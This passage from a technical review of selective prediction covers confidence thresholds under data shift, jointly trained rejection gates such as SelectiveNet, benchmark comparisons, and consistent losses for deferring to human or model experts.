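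When Chatrath and colleagues aimed directly at the target during selection, only 46% of policies qualified across a range of targets, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher. They attribute the failures to selection bias, but that is probably only part of the explanation. A policy whose true reliability exactly equals the target would fail a 95% lower-bound test about 95% of the time, even without any search. So failing to qualify often means that 375 cases were too few to prove the claim. Keeping the test cases separate from those used for selection is still worthwhile, because the test is valid however complicated the search was, as long as nobody adjusts the policy after seeing the result. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that a margin of 7.5 points would have let GLM-5.2 qualify, but using that margin now would require new test cases.

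### Thresholds on changed data

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, usually from 15 to 18 still frames. With no effective threshold, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. A threshold of 0.71 on its stated confidence cut this to 9.4%, with 63.7% of the questions answered. The paper gives no guarantee for these observed rates. With 18 errors in 191 answers, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate would be nearly 14%, even for a single threshold fixed in advance.

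Ortiz then gave the model only six frames per video.

| | 15 to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with no effective threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Errors at the 0.71 threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Coverage at the 0.71 threshold | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Average token-probability confidence | 0.870 | 0.876 |

Stated confidence tracked accuracy reasonably well when the number of frames was cut by two-thirds. Average confidence fell by about three points, and the chance of being right fell by about four. The threshold kept the error rate where it was, though coverage fell by ten points. Ortiz concludes from the small change in confidence that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence, but confidence should follow the chance of being right, which also changed little.

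The token probabilities support Ortiz's conclusion better. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy on a simpler prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average token-probability confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

Other changes in the data have made thresholds fail. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a gate on CLINC, a collection of user requests that includes some fitting none of the available categories. When such requests rose to 30% of the traffic, accuracy on accepted answers fell to 75.3% under the old policy. Reweighting the labelled cases to match the new mix restored accuracy to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%. Reweighting works only if the right answer to each kind of case stays the same. When the right answers changed, the change could not be detected from the inputs, so the gate needed new labels. These restored accuracy at about half the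 coverage after a mild change, but after a change twice as large, the recalibrated gate abstained on every case.

A safety margin helps keep errors below the limit when the data shift, but does not guarantee it. *CARE* (2026), which limits omissions in medical summaries, applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another. Omissions stayed within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had been conservative, which left room for the shift. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), even the best rules with useful coverage exceeded a 10% limit in two or three of 27 tests on shifted data.

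A transferred threshold can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) transferred thresholds from MMLU to ARC and found that the Qwen and Gemma models answered no questions. Changing the prompt alone may require a new threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) applied a corrected binomial bound to GPT-5 mini and found that incentives stated in the prompt changed how many answers passed at the same risk limit.

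### Do gates trained on past errors hold up better or worse?

If a confidence threshold fails on new data, one response is to train a gate to recognize the cases that the model gets badly wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* argues that designers should use confidence instead, because gates trained on such "exceptions" degrade on new data. This empirical claim is more contentious than the paper's theorem, which states that selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it as a whole. The theorem is close to a restatement of what a useful ranking means, as the paper acknowledges.

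The main test used MovieLens, a set of film ratings. The paper labelled the 5% of training ratings with the largest prediction errors as exceptions and trained a classifier to recognize them. The classifier's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on the training data but 0.61 to 0.62 on later ratings, new users and new films, where large errors were about three times as common.

The classifier clearly did worse on the shifted data, but the cause is uncertain because the comparison is with training data and there is no held-out set from the original population. A rating model usually makes smaller errors on the ratings it was trained on, so some of the drop might have appeared without any shift.

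The paper's own comparison of gates also weakens its advice. The table gives the typical prediction error on later ratings, in rating points, after each gate discards the cases it ranks as least reliable. The last column shows in how many of five steps discarding another 5% increased the error.

| Gate | Nothing discarded | 10% discarded | 25% discarded | Steps that made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
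| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 |
| Confidence from number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 |
| Trained to predict large errors | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 | 1 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 |

The trained gate lost accuracy on new data but still beat the count-based confidence score, which ended up worse than random. That score uses the number of past ratings, which indicates how much data the model had about a user or film but gives little indication of whether tastes have since changed. Disagreement among models did best. The results therefore support caution about trained gates, but not a general preference for confidence scores over them.

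Recalibrating the count-based threshold on recent ratings did not solve this. The paper reports that it made the average error slightly worse, but the whole difference comes from the first block of data, which had no earlier results to recalibrate on. The two versions performed almost identically in the other three blocks. This fits the paper's explanation that a new threshold can't correct a score that puts cases in the wrong order.

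Better information helped, but trained gates did not always benefit from it. A gate that used only how recent and frequent the ratings were reduced the error to 1.018 with 25% discarded. A logistic regression trained on both that information and the rating counts had an error of 1.043, worse than discarding nothing.

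## Training a separate gate to reject uncertain cases

The gate trained on film ratings learned from the mistakes of a finished model. A more ambitious approach is to train the model and the gate together. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) argued for this approach in two-class problems. Their reason was that a simple classifier can be least confident on cases it should not reject, and moving the confidence threshold doesn't fix this.

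### A predictor and a rejection function

Their system consists of two functions. The predictor $h$ answers "positive" if $h(x)$ is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The rejection function $r$ releases the answer if $r(x)$ is above zero and declines otherwise. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and a cost $c$ for declining, the loss on one case is

$$L(h,r,x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\,h(x)\le 0]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)>0]+c\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)\le 0]$$

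The first term adds 1 to the loss for each wrong answer the gate accepts, and the second adds $c$ for each rejection. Training searches for the pair $(h, r)$ with the lowest average loss, and $h$ and $r$ can come from different families of functions. A confidence threshold is the special case $r(x)=|h(x)|-\gamma$, where the gate depends only on how far $h(x)$ is from zero.

If $h(x)$ is the true probability of a positive minus one half, this special case is Chow's rule, which is optimal. But designers often choose $h$ from a limited family, such as linear functions, that can't represent the true probability.

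For example, suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Cases below 0.4 are always negative, cases from 0.4 to 0.8 are always positive, and cases above 0.8 are equally likely to be positive or negative. The best classifier with a single cut-off answers "positive" above 0.4, so $h(x)=x-0.4$ and its confidence is the distance from 0.4. It gets half of the cases above 0.8 wrong, which is 10% of all cases.

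At 80% coverage, the distance gate rejects the 20% of cases with $x$ closest to 0.4, those from 0.3 to 0.5. The classifier was right on all of these, so all the errors remain but there are fewer answers, and selective risk rises to 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. A separate gate that rejects $x$ above 0.8 leaves no errors.

| Gate | Rejects | Coverage | Selective risk | Average loss at $c=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
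| None | nothing | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Distance from 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 80% | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Separate | above 0.8 | 80% | 0% | 0.05 |

Raising the distance threshold increases the error rate, because the coin flips are farther from 0.4 than any other cases. At 20% coverage, the distance gate releases only coin flips, and half of its answers are wrong.

A threshold on the true class probability avoids this problem. The probability of the more likely label is 1 up to 0.8 and 0.5 beyond it, so a cut-off of 0.9 rejects exactly the cases where both labels are equally likely. The fault therefore lies in the estimate, not the threshold, because distance from the boundary is a poor guide to the chance of being right. Logistic regression would not fix this, because it converts distance into probability with an increasing function, which leaves the cases ranked in the same order.

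The separate gate in the example uses only the classifier's own output, rejecting whenever $h(x)$ is above 0.4. Measuring distance discards the sign of that output, and the sign matters here because only "positive" answers are ever wrong. The answer-only rule for MRI slices worked for some models for a similar reason. With more than one input, a gate could also use features that the predictor ignores. For example, blur in a scan may be no help in detecting a tumour but very useful for deciding whether to trust the reading.

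### What the first experiments compared

The loss above jumps between values, so it is hard to minimize directly. Cortes and colleagues replaced it with a surrogate, a smoother function that is never below the original loss and that standard software can minimize. They proved that minimizing the surrogate over all possible functions gives the same decisions as the optimal predictor and gate. Their bound on the true loss includes one penalty for the complexity of the predictor's family and another, multiplied by $1+c$, for the complexity of the gate's family, so more complex gates need more data for the same guarantee.

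Tests on seven small public datasets compared the method with an algorithm that puts a threshold on the size of $h(x)$. With $c=0.25$, the separate gate had the lower average loss on six of the seven, and the improvement was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. One of the five significant results is inconsistent as printed. On the pima dataset, the separate gate rejected 70% of cases, which alone would add 0.175 to the loss, but the table gives a total loss of 0.171.

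The experiments also changed the classifier, so they can't show how much the gate contributed. On the skin dataset, the new method gave wrong answers on 3.0% of cases and rejected another 5.2%. Even if its classifier was wrong on every rejected case, its error rate without a gate would be 8.2%. The older method gave wrong answers on at least 12% of all cases even with its gate, so much of the improvement on this dataset must have come from a better classifier.

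### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (2019) brought joint training to deep networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare it to an exam in which students answer any five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who spreads the same effort over all ten. Likewise, a network that can decline a fifth of its cases might do better by concentrating on the other four fifths during training.

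SelectiveNet has a shared body, which turns the input into an internal representation, and three outputs, called heads:

- The prediction head, $f$, gives the answer.
- The selection head, $g$, gives a number between 0 and 1. The system releases the answer if the number is high enough.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the answer, but only during training.

Write $\ell$ for the loss on one prediction, $\bar g$ for the average of $g$ over the training cases and $\kappa$ for the coverage the user wants. The selective loss is

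$$\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)}=\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}+\lambda\,\max(0,\;\kappa-\bar g)^2$$

The fraction is selective risk with soft decisions, so a case with $g=0.3$ counts as 0.3 of a case. The second term is the coverage penalty. Without it, the network could get a very low loss by accepting only a few easy cases. With $\lambda=32$, the value used in the paper, and a target of 80%, average acceptance of 70% adds a penalty of 0.32, while 79% adds only 0.0032. Coverage above the target adds no penalty.

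No training label tells the selection head which cases to reject. It learns from how the fraction changes. If $\hat R$ is the fraction's current value, then raising $g(x_i)$ slightly changes the fraction at a rate of

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\hat R}{\sum_j g(x_j)}$$

This is positive when the loss on case $i$ is above the average for accepted cases. Training therefore lowers $g$ on these cases and raises it on the others, until the coverage penalty counteracts the change. Because the head computes $g$ from the input alone, it learns to recognize the kinds of input on which the predictor tends to have a high loss.

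The selection head also affects what the predictor learns. A case with $g$ near zero contributes almost nothing to the fraction, so the prediction head hardly trains on it. Early in training this is dangerous, because the network could settle on the wrong subset before it has learned useful features. The auxiliary head prevents this by making the shared body learn from every case:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

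Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the ordinary average loss of the auxiliary head, and Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

The coverage penalty doesn't guarantee the target coverage on new data. Networks trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.3% of test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by using unlabelled images to set the cut-off on $g$, so that the intended share of those images scored above it. The selection head then supplies a score that a threshold turns into decisions, as with any other confidence score.

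They compared SelectiveNet with a cut-off on the highest class probability of an ordinary network of the same type.

| Dataset and coverage | Selective risk, SelectiveNet | Selective risk, highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |
| House numbers, 95% | 1.40% | 1.39% |
| House numbers, 80% | 0.53% | 0.61% |
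| Cats and dogs, 80% | 0.35% | 0.68% |

The relative improvements are large, but the error counts are small, at about 22 and 29 among the 7,000 images accepted at 70% coverage on CIFAR-10.

One of the paper's tests casts some doubt on the exam analogy. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained networks for five levels of coverage, then adjusted each network's cut-off to test it at all five levels. If specializing helps, the network trained for a given level should do best there. At both 80% and 85% coverage, the network trained for 90% had the lowest error (0.79% and 1.35%, against 0.86% and 1.43% for the networks trained for those levels). These differences are within the noise of three runs. The results suggest that training for exactly the right coverage has little or no benefit over training for roughly the right coverage.

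The evidence that joint training changes the representation is stronger. In a two-dimensional map of CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network separated the classes fairly well, even among the images its gate rejected. SelectiveNet mixed up the classes of its rejected images and put most of them in one central cluster. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that the network saves capacity by not learning to tell these images apart. If so, the rejected cases are hard partly because of the gate, and anyone who later wants an answer on them may get a worse one than an ordinary network would give.

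### Replacing the trained gate with the classifier's own score

SelectiveNet changes both the classifier and the gate, so its advantage could come from either. In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the two by training a network with the SelectiveNet loss, then ignoring its selection head and rejecting cases where the prediction head's highest class probability fell below a cut-off. They reported that this did better than the trained gate on every dataset and at every level of coverage they tested, and concluded that the gate should be based on the classifier itself.

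This result weakens the case for SelectiveNet's selection head. The head's only purpose is to choose which cases to accept, yet selecting cases by a number that the prediction head already produces worked better. Joint training could still help produce a better classifier.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets (20 of images and 24 of tables). Earlier studies had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets. Some of the methods add an "abstain" class to the classifier, some train a selection head as SelectiveNet does, and the rest compute a score from a classifier's output or train a second model to estimate its errors. Pugnana and colleagues tested seven coverage targets from 70% to 99% and set each cut-off on held-out cases. To make results comparable across easy and hard datasets,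 they divided each method's selective risk by that of a rule that always predicts the most common class. Lower values are better.

| Gate | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, averaged over ten networks | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Highest class probability, one network | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
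| REG, a second model that predicts the classifier's loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The first two gates had the lowest average values of all 18 methods. DG, which adds an "abstain" class, was the worst on two-class data, going from 0.615 to 0.564. REG did poorly partly because it trains its classifier on only half the training data and keeps the other half for the second model. It was therefore already behind at 99% coverage, where the gate has little effect, but it also gained far less than the others from rejecting cases.

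The ten-network average always ranked first in the statistical tests, but it belonged to a leading group of 8 to 14 methods, depending on the task and coverage, with no statistically significant differences between them. These results suggest that a trained gate's advantage, if any, is too small or too inconsistent to show up across 44 datasets. They don't establish Pugnana and colleagues' stronger conclusion that most methods perform equally well, because a test of 18 methods at once can miss real differences.

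The benchmark only partly supports Feng and colleagues. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods in at least one setting when it used its own gate, but never when it used the highest class probability. However, a variant of SelectiveNet with an extra loss term was significantly worse at least once with each gate, so changing the gate is not always enough to make a jointly trained classifier match the best methods.

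These results come from a single training run on each dataset, with only the test cases resampled. They cover only images and tables, so they provide no direct evidence about language models. The highest class probability also isn't necessarily the best score to take from a classifier. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* points out that scores based on softmax probabilities are sensitive to the scale of the logits, which is also why temperature scaling could reorder cases. It proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits instead.

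### Rejected classes, unfamiliar images and strict limits

A low error rate among accepted cases doesn't show which cases the gate rejects. On seven two-class datasets where one class was rare, Pugnana and colleagues compared the rare class's share of accepted cases with its share of all cases. For SelectiveNet, the ratio was 0.946 at 99% coverage and 0.375 at 70%, the worst result of any method. If 20% of loan applicants default, a ratio of 0.375 means defaulters make up 7.5% of the applicants the model decides on. The ratio fell below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods. It stayed close to 1 for only two, both of which choose cases by a criterion designed for unbalanced classes.

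A gate that minimizes errors should reject more cases from rare classes when those classes are harder to recognize, as they often are. But if defaulters are the rare class, the person who handles the rejected cases will see an unusually high share of them and may come to treat rejection as a sign of default, as Pugnana and colleagues warn.

They also gave the gates images made of random pixels, which a good gate should always reject. No method did so on all 20 image datasets. The best gate, which uses disagreement among ten networks, still accepted 22% of these images on average across the datasets and coverage targets. Training a gate on a classifier's errors does not specifically prepare it to recognize inputs unlike anything in the training data.

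The third test applied the procedure for guaranteed risk from the previous section, set so that the error rate should exceed the limit at most once in a thousand times. The strictest limit was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. At that limit, the ten-network average had a mean error rate of about a third of the limit, while REG's was almost three times the limit. A valid procedure shouldn't exceed the limit by this much, however poor the score. One possible cause is the flaw in the original algorithm, which can return a threshold that failed its own check. Weak scores would trigger it more often, because fewer of their thresholds can pass.

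### When joint training is unnecessary

A gate that is separate from the confidence score does not have to be trained together with the predictor. In the coin-flip example, the best cut-off for the classifier is 0.4 with or without a gate, so a designer could train the classifier first, freeze it, and then learn to reject everything above 0.8. Joint training is worthwhile only if adding a gate changes which predictor is best.

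Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, study models that either predict a number or decline to answer. The loss is the squared error if the model answers and a fixed penalty $c$ if it declines. The best prediction is the average outcome for the given input, and the best gate declines when the variance of outcomes for that input exceeds $c$.

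If the predictor's family includes the function that gives this average, that function is the best predictor for every possible gate, because the gate changes which inputs count but not the best prediction for each one. The designer can therefore train the predictor on all the data, ignoring rejection, and learn the gate afterwards. Li and colleagues call this no-rejection learning. They extend the result to classification, where the family has to include the best possible classifier. Both results assume unlimited data. When the family lacks the best predictor, they bound the extra loss in regression by the sum of the predictor's error and the error in the gate's estimate of risk.

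Training the predictor and gate jointly can do harm, even with a rich family of functions. Suppose two groups of cases are equally common, and declining a case adds a loss of 1. Outcomes average 10 in group A and 0 in group B, with a variance of 0.1 in each. The predictor starts by answering 0 for every case. Its expected squared error in group A is 100.1, so the gate declines all of group A. The predictor's answers for group A then have no effect on the loss, so training never improves them, and declining those cases still gives the lower loss. The average loss stays at 0.55, although a predictor trained on all the data would reach 0.1.

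The gate can reject a case as unpredictable when the model just hasn't learned it yet. Li and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, training can get stuck this way whether it adjusts the gate and the predictor in turn or together in small steps. SelectiveNet's auxiliary head reduces this risk because the shared layers keep learning from rejected cases, but those cases still get little weight in training the prediction head.

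When the classifier must come from a limited family, training it jointly with the gate can work better than training the two separately. Li and colleagues give an example, adapted from a 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues, in which a straight line divides 35 points into two classes and a human who is always right handles the rejected points. The most accurate line classifies 24 points correctly, but the system must send 20 points to the human to get 34 of the 35 right. Another line classifies only 21 correctly, but the system reaches the same total by sending 15. The second line needs fewer rejections because its mistakes are concentrated where the gate can reject them.

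Deep networks are flexible enough that the first situation is often the more realistic one. However, nobody can check whether a network's family contains the best possible classifier, and even if it does, training on limited data may not find it. The benchmark results are consistent with the first situation, since ordinary training followed by a threshold was hard to beat.

### What consistency theory covers

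Joint training on a surrogate makes sense only if the surrogate is consistent, meaning that a low surrogate loss leads to a low rejection loss. Cortes and colleagues proved consistency for two classes in 2016, but extending the result to more classes was difficult. Mao reports that Ni and colleagues tried in 2019 to find consistent surrogates for a separate predictor and rejector with many classes, and left the problem open.

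Mao's thesis proves guarantees for training systems to reject uncertain cases with a surrogate loss, which is minimized in place of the rejection loss. It covers systems with a separate rejection function and systems that treat rejection as one more class. For each, it analyzes both training the two parts together and training the predictor first with a standard loss. The guarantees bound the gap between a system's rejection loss and the lowest achievable within a specific family of functions, such as one type of network, in terms of the same gap for the surrogate loss. Older results often assumed that training could choose from all possible functions.

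These guarantees remove one objection to trained gates, that training might minimize the wrong objective. They don't show that training will reach the minimum, that the best gate in the family performs well, or that a trained gate is better than a threshold. In the coin-flip example, a consistent method with a flexible enough gate would learn to reject everything above 0.8, the same region that a threshold on the true probability rejects.

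### Separate parts, but not necessarily separate information

The gate can be a separate component. Feng and colleagues could discard SelectiveNet's selection head and still have a working classifier. ConfidNet, a 2019 method in the benchmark, goes further and leaves the trained classifier unchanged. It adds a second network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, since the correct class is unknown when the system is in use. But both methods separate the gate from the classifier's own confidence by training a second confidence score, which is meant to rise with the chance of a correct answer, and applying a threshold to it.

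For deep networks, there is only weak evidence that a separate gate's score contains information that the classifier's confidence lacks. Replacing the selection head with the highest class probability shows which ranks cases better, but not whether the head adds information, because two scores of similar quality can make different mistakes. A direct test would check whether combining the two ranks cases better than the highest class probability alone. Rabanser and Papernot came close to this test with an extra network, but its gain on CIFAR-100 disappeared when the classifier was an ensemble.

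A gate can also use helpful extra information without being trained. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a method that saves copies of a network during training and measures how much their answers to a new case disagree with the final network's answer. This gate has no trained parts of its own, but it uses information missing from the final network's class probabilities. For image classifiers, disagreement among separately trained networks has the best record as a source of extra information. Averaging the networks' predictions includes this disagreement in the confidence score, where an ordinary threshold can use it.

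## Learning to defer when the gate must also judge the expert

The gates discussed so far only had to estimate whether the model was right. When a specific alternative handles the declined cases, the gate must also estimate how well that alternative would do. Researchers call this alternative the expert, whether it is a doctor, a crowdworker or a larger model.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model is right on case $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the expert is right, and $c$ the cost of asking, measured in errors. Answering has an expected loss of $1-p(x)$, and deferring has an expected loss of $1-q(x)+c$. The best gate therefore defers when

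$$q(x)-c>p(x).$$

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other gate has a lower expected loss for a given model and expert. If the expert is equally good on every case, the rule reduces to a fixed cut-off on $p(x)$, as in Chow's rule.

Suppose there are two cases and the expert has time for one.

| | Model's chance of being right | Expert's chance of being right | Gain from deferring |
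|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Case 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.09 |

Suppose a model has a 0.60 chance of being right on case 1 and 0.90 on case 2, while the expert's chances are 0.55 and 0.99. A gate that uses only the model's confidence defers case 1, which gives 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45 expected correct answers. This is worse than deferring nothing, which gives 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50. Deferring case 2 instead gives 0.60 + 0.99 = 1.59. If each deferral carries a penalty of 0.10, the model should keep both cases, because deferring case 2 gains only 0.09.

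The model's confidence is not enough to decide when to defer, even if it is perfectly calibrated. The better gate still depends on probability estimates, but it needs both the probability that the model is correct and the probability that the expert is correct.

### From a fixed penalty to a particular expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Their example is a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. A rule with a fixed penalty for rejection would send these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor misses them even more often, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

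Madras and colleagues define the loss for one case as the model's loss if the model answers and the expert's loss if it defers. The expert's loss replaces the fixed penalty in earlier work, and they show that the two approaches coincide when the expert's loss is the same on every case. The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of extra tests. The gate doesn't receive that information, so it has to learn from past decisions which cases the expert tends to handle well.

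Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a multiclass version of this loss is not consistent, so minimizing it can lead to the wrong decisions even with unlimited data. A network they trained with it on CIFAR-10 learned never to defer. They explain that the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring offered no benefit.

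### "Defer" as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag's own solution adds one output to an ordinary classifier. The softmax function divides the total probability among the $K$ classes and the extra option "defer", written $\perp$. Let $s_k$ be the share of option $k$, $y$ the right label and $m$ the expert's answer. The surrogate loss is

$$L=-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right label. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it falls as the network gives more probability to "defer". The probabilities must add up to 1, so in these cases the two terms compete. The system then chooses the option with the highest probability.

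To see why this gives the right rule, consider many cases with the same input. Label $k$ is right with probability $\eta_k$, and the expert is right with probability $q$. On average, the loss gives a weight of $\eta_k$ to each label and $q$ to "defer", and it is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights:

$$s_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+q},\qquad s_\perp=\frac{q}{1+q}$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best label. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expert has a 0.8 probability of being right, the shares are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and the system defers.

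An older method, which Mozannar and Sontag credit to Raghu and colleagues (2019), trains one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then defers if the second is more confident. This method is also consistent. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, training with the new loss gave accuracy about one percentage point higher on average. With only 2,000 training images, the new loss reached 70.1% and the older method 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this larger gap to training one network instead of two, so the main benefit of joint training in this test was that it needed less data.

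Joint training should also help when the predictor comes from a limited family and has to specialize. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 artificial problems with linear models and an expert who was good at one of two groups. The loss above only matched the method that uses two separate models. A variant of the loss was 6.4 points better. It ignores the right label on every case the expert gets right, so the classifier can concentrate on the others, but Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that this variant is no longer consistent.

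Consistency therefore didn't deliver the main benefit of joint training in this test. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function, and linear models can't. Theorists have since looked for losses that also work within a limited family of models. One requirement is that minimizing the loss should find a predictor and gate that make no errors together, if the family contains such a pair. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that Mozannar and Sontag's loss and its early successors don't meet this requirement.

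### Estimates of the expert's accuracy above 100%

Solving the formula for $s_\perp$ gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy:

$$q=\frac{s_\perp}{1-s_\perp}$$

If "defer" has a share of 0.6, the expert's estimated chance of being right is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is impossible. A perfectly trained network would never give "defer" more than half of the probability, because $q$ can't exceed 1, but the softmax function doesn't enforce that limit.

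Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they capped these values at 1, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, was still 7.58%.

When there is no penalty for asking the expert, the fault doesn't change the decision on those images, because a share above one half is always the largest. It matters if the user subtracts a penalty afterwards. An estimate of 1.5 is at least 0.5 above any probability the model can give its own answer, so the system would defer even if the model gave its own answer a probability of 1 and the penalty for asking were nearly half the penalty for an error. The estimate also misleads anyone who uses it to judge the risk of relying on the expert.

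Their repair, called one-versus-all, replaces the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and for "defer". If $g_\perp$ is the raw score for "defer", the estimate becomes

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_\perp}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Training pushes this output up when the expert was right and down when the expert was wrong, as in any two-class problem. The calibration error in the same simulation fell to 3.01%, and Verma and Nalisnick prove that the new loss is consistent. One drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

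This loss sums separate terms, one for each output. The gate and the classifier affect each other only through shared layers, so the system is close to the older method of comparing two confidence estimates, except that one network produces both.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) argue in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that softmax does not cause the fault. They prove that any loss of this form has the same fault if it treats "defer" as interchangeable with the classes. Exactly one label is right, so raising the probability of one label should lower the probability of the others, but the expert can be right whichever label is correct. To fix the fault, they keep softmax for the classes and estimate the expert's accuracy with a separate function limited to values between 0 and 1. Rounding estimates above 100% down to 100% is a poor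 substitute, because the estimate should be lower still by an unknown amount.

### Fitting the gate after the predictor

Joint training has another problem when the penalty for deferring to the expert is high. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that existing losses can then leave the classifier undertrained.

The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss shows how, since it weights each option by the difference between the largest penalty and that option's own penalty. The penalty is 0 for the right label, 1 for a wrong label, and $1+c$ for deferring to an expert who errs. When the expert is wrong, the right label therefore has a weight of $1+c$ and each wrong label has a weight of $c$. With 100 classes and $c=0.1$, the right label has a weight of 1.1, while the weights of the 99 wrong labels total 9.9. The right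 label still has the largest single weight, which is enough with unlimited data, but 90% of the weight on these cases goes to wrong labels.

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this by training the classifier first and fitting the gate afterwards. The same approach works for rejection when the predictor's family is rich enough, and Mao's thesis extends the guarantees to several experts. A hospital that changes its expert or its costs can also refit the gate without retraining the classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) considers only this post-hoc setting. However, a fixed classifier can't specialize in the cases where the expert is weak.

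### When the first model's confidence is enough

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a larger one only for some cases. Most cascades make that decision with a threshold on the small model's confidence, regardless of the larger model's strengths. Jitkrittum and colleagues asked why this often works well.

They prove that confidence alone gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the share of cases deferred if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right, $p(x)$, gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model, $p(x)-q(x)$. The rankings disagree in the two-case example because case 1 has the lower $p$ but the larger advantage, 0.05 compared with −0.09 in case 2.

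A second model that is equally accurate on every case always satisfies the condition. So does one whose accuracy rises and falls with the first model's, but by less. If the first model's chance of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second's rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the gain from deferring falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the cases where the first model is least confident are still the best ones to defer. Larger models of the same general kind may often behave like this, which would explain why simple cascades do well.

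Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations where confidence can fail:

- The second model is a specialist, so it is worse than the first on some of the cases that the first finds hard.
- Some labels are random. The first model is unsure about these cases, but the second can't predict them either, so the extra computation achieves nothing.
- The data change after training, and the two models cope with the change differently.

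To test the first, they paired a general image classifier with a larger network trained on all the dog images in ImageNet and a varying share of the other images. When the larger network was trained on all the images, adding its confidence to the gate made little difference. When its training included only 2% or 4% of the non-dog images, a gate that used only the general classifier's confidence sent the larger network many pictures it couldn't recognize, and a gate that compared both models' confidence was clearly more accurate.

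That gate has to run both models on every image, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the benefit of deferring from the first model's class probabilities alone. These gates beat the confidence threshold in all three situations, but gave little or no improvement when the second model was a good generalist or the data hadn't changed.

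The small network's only input is the first model's output, but it uses more of that output than the top probability. Suppose the first model splits its probability equally between two breeds of dog on one image and between two kinds of boat on another. Its confidence is 50% on both, but only the first image should go to a dog specialist.

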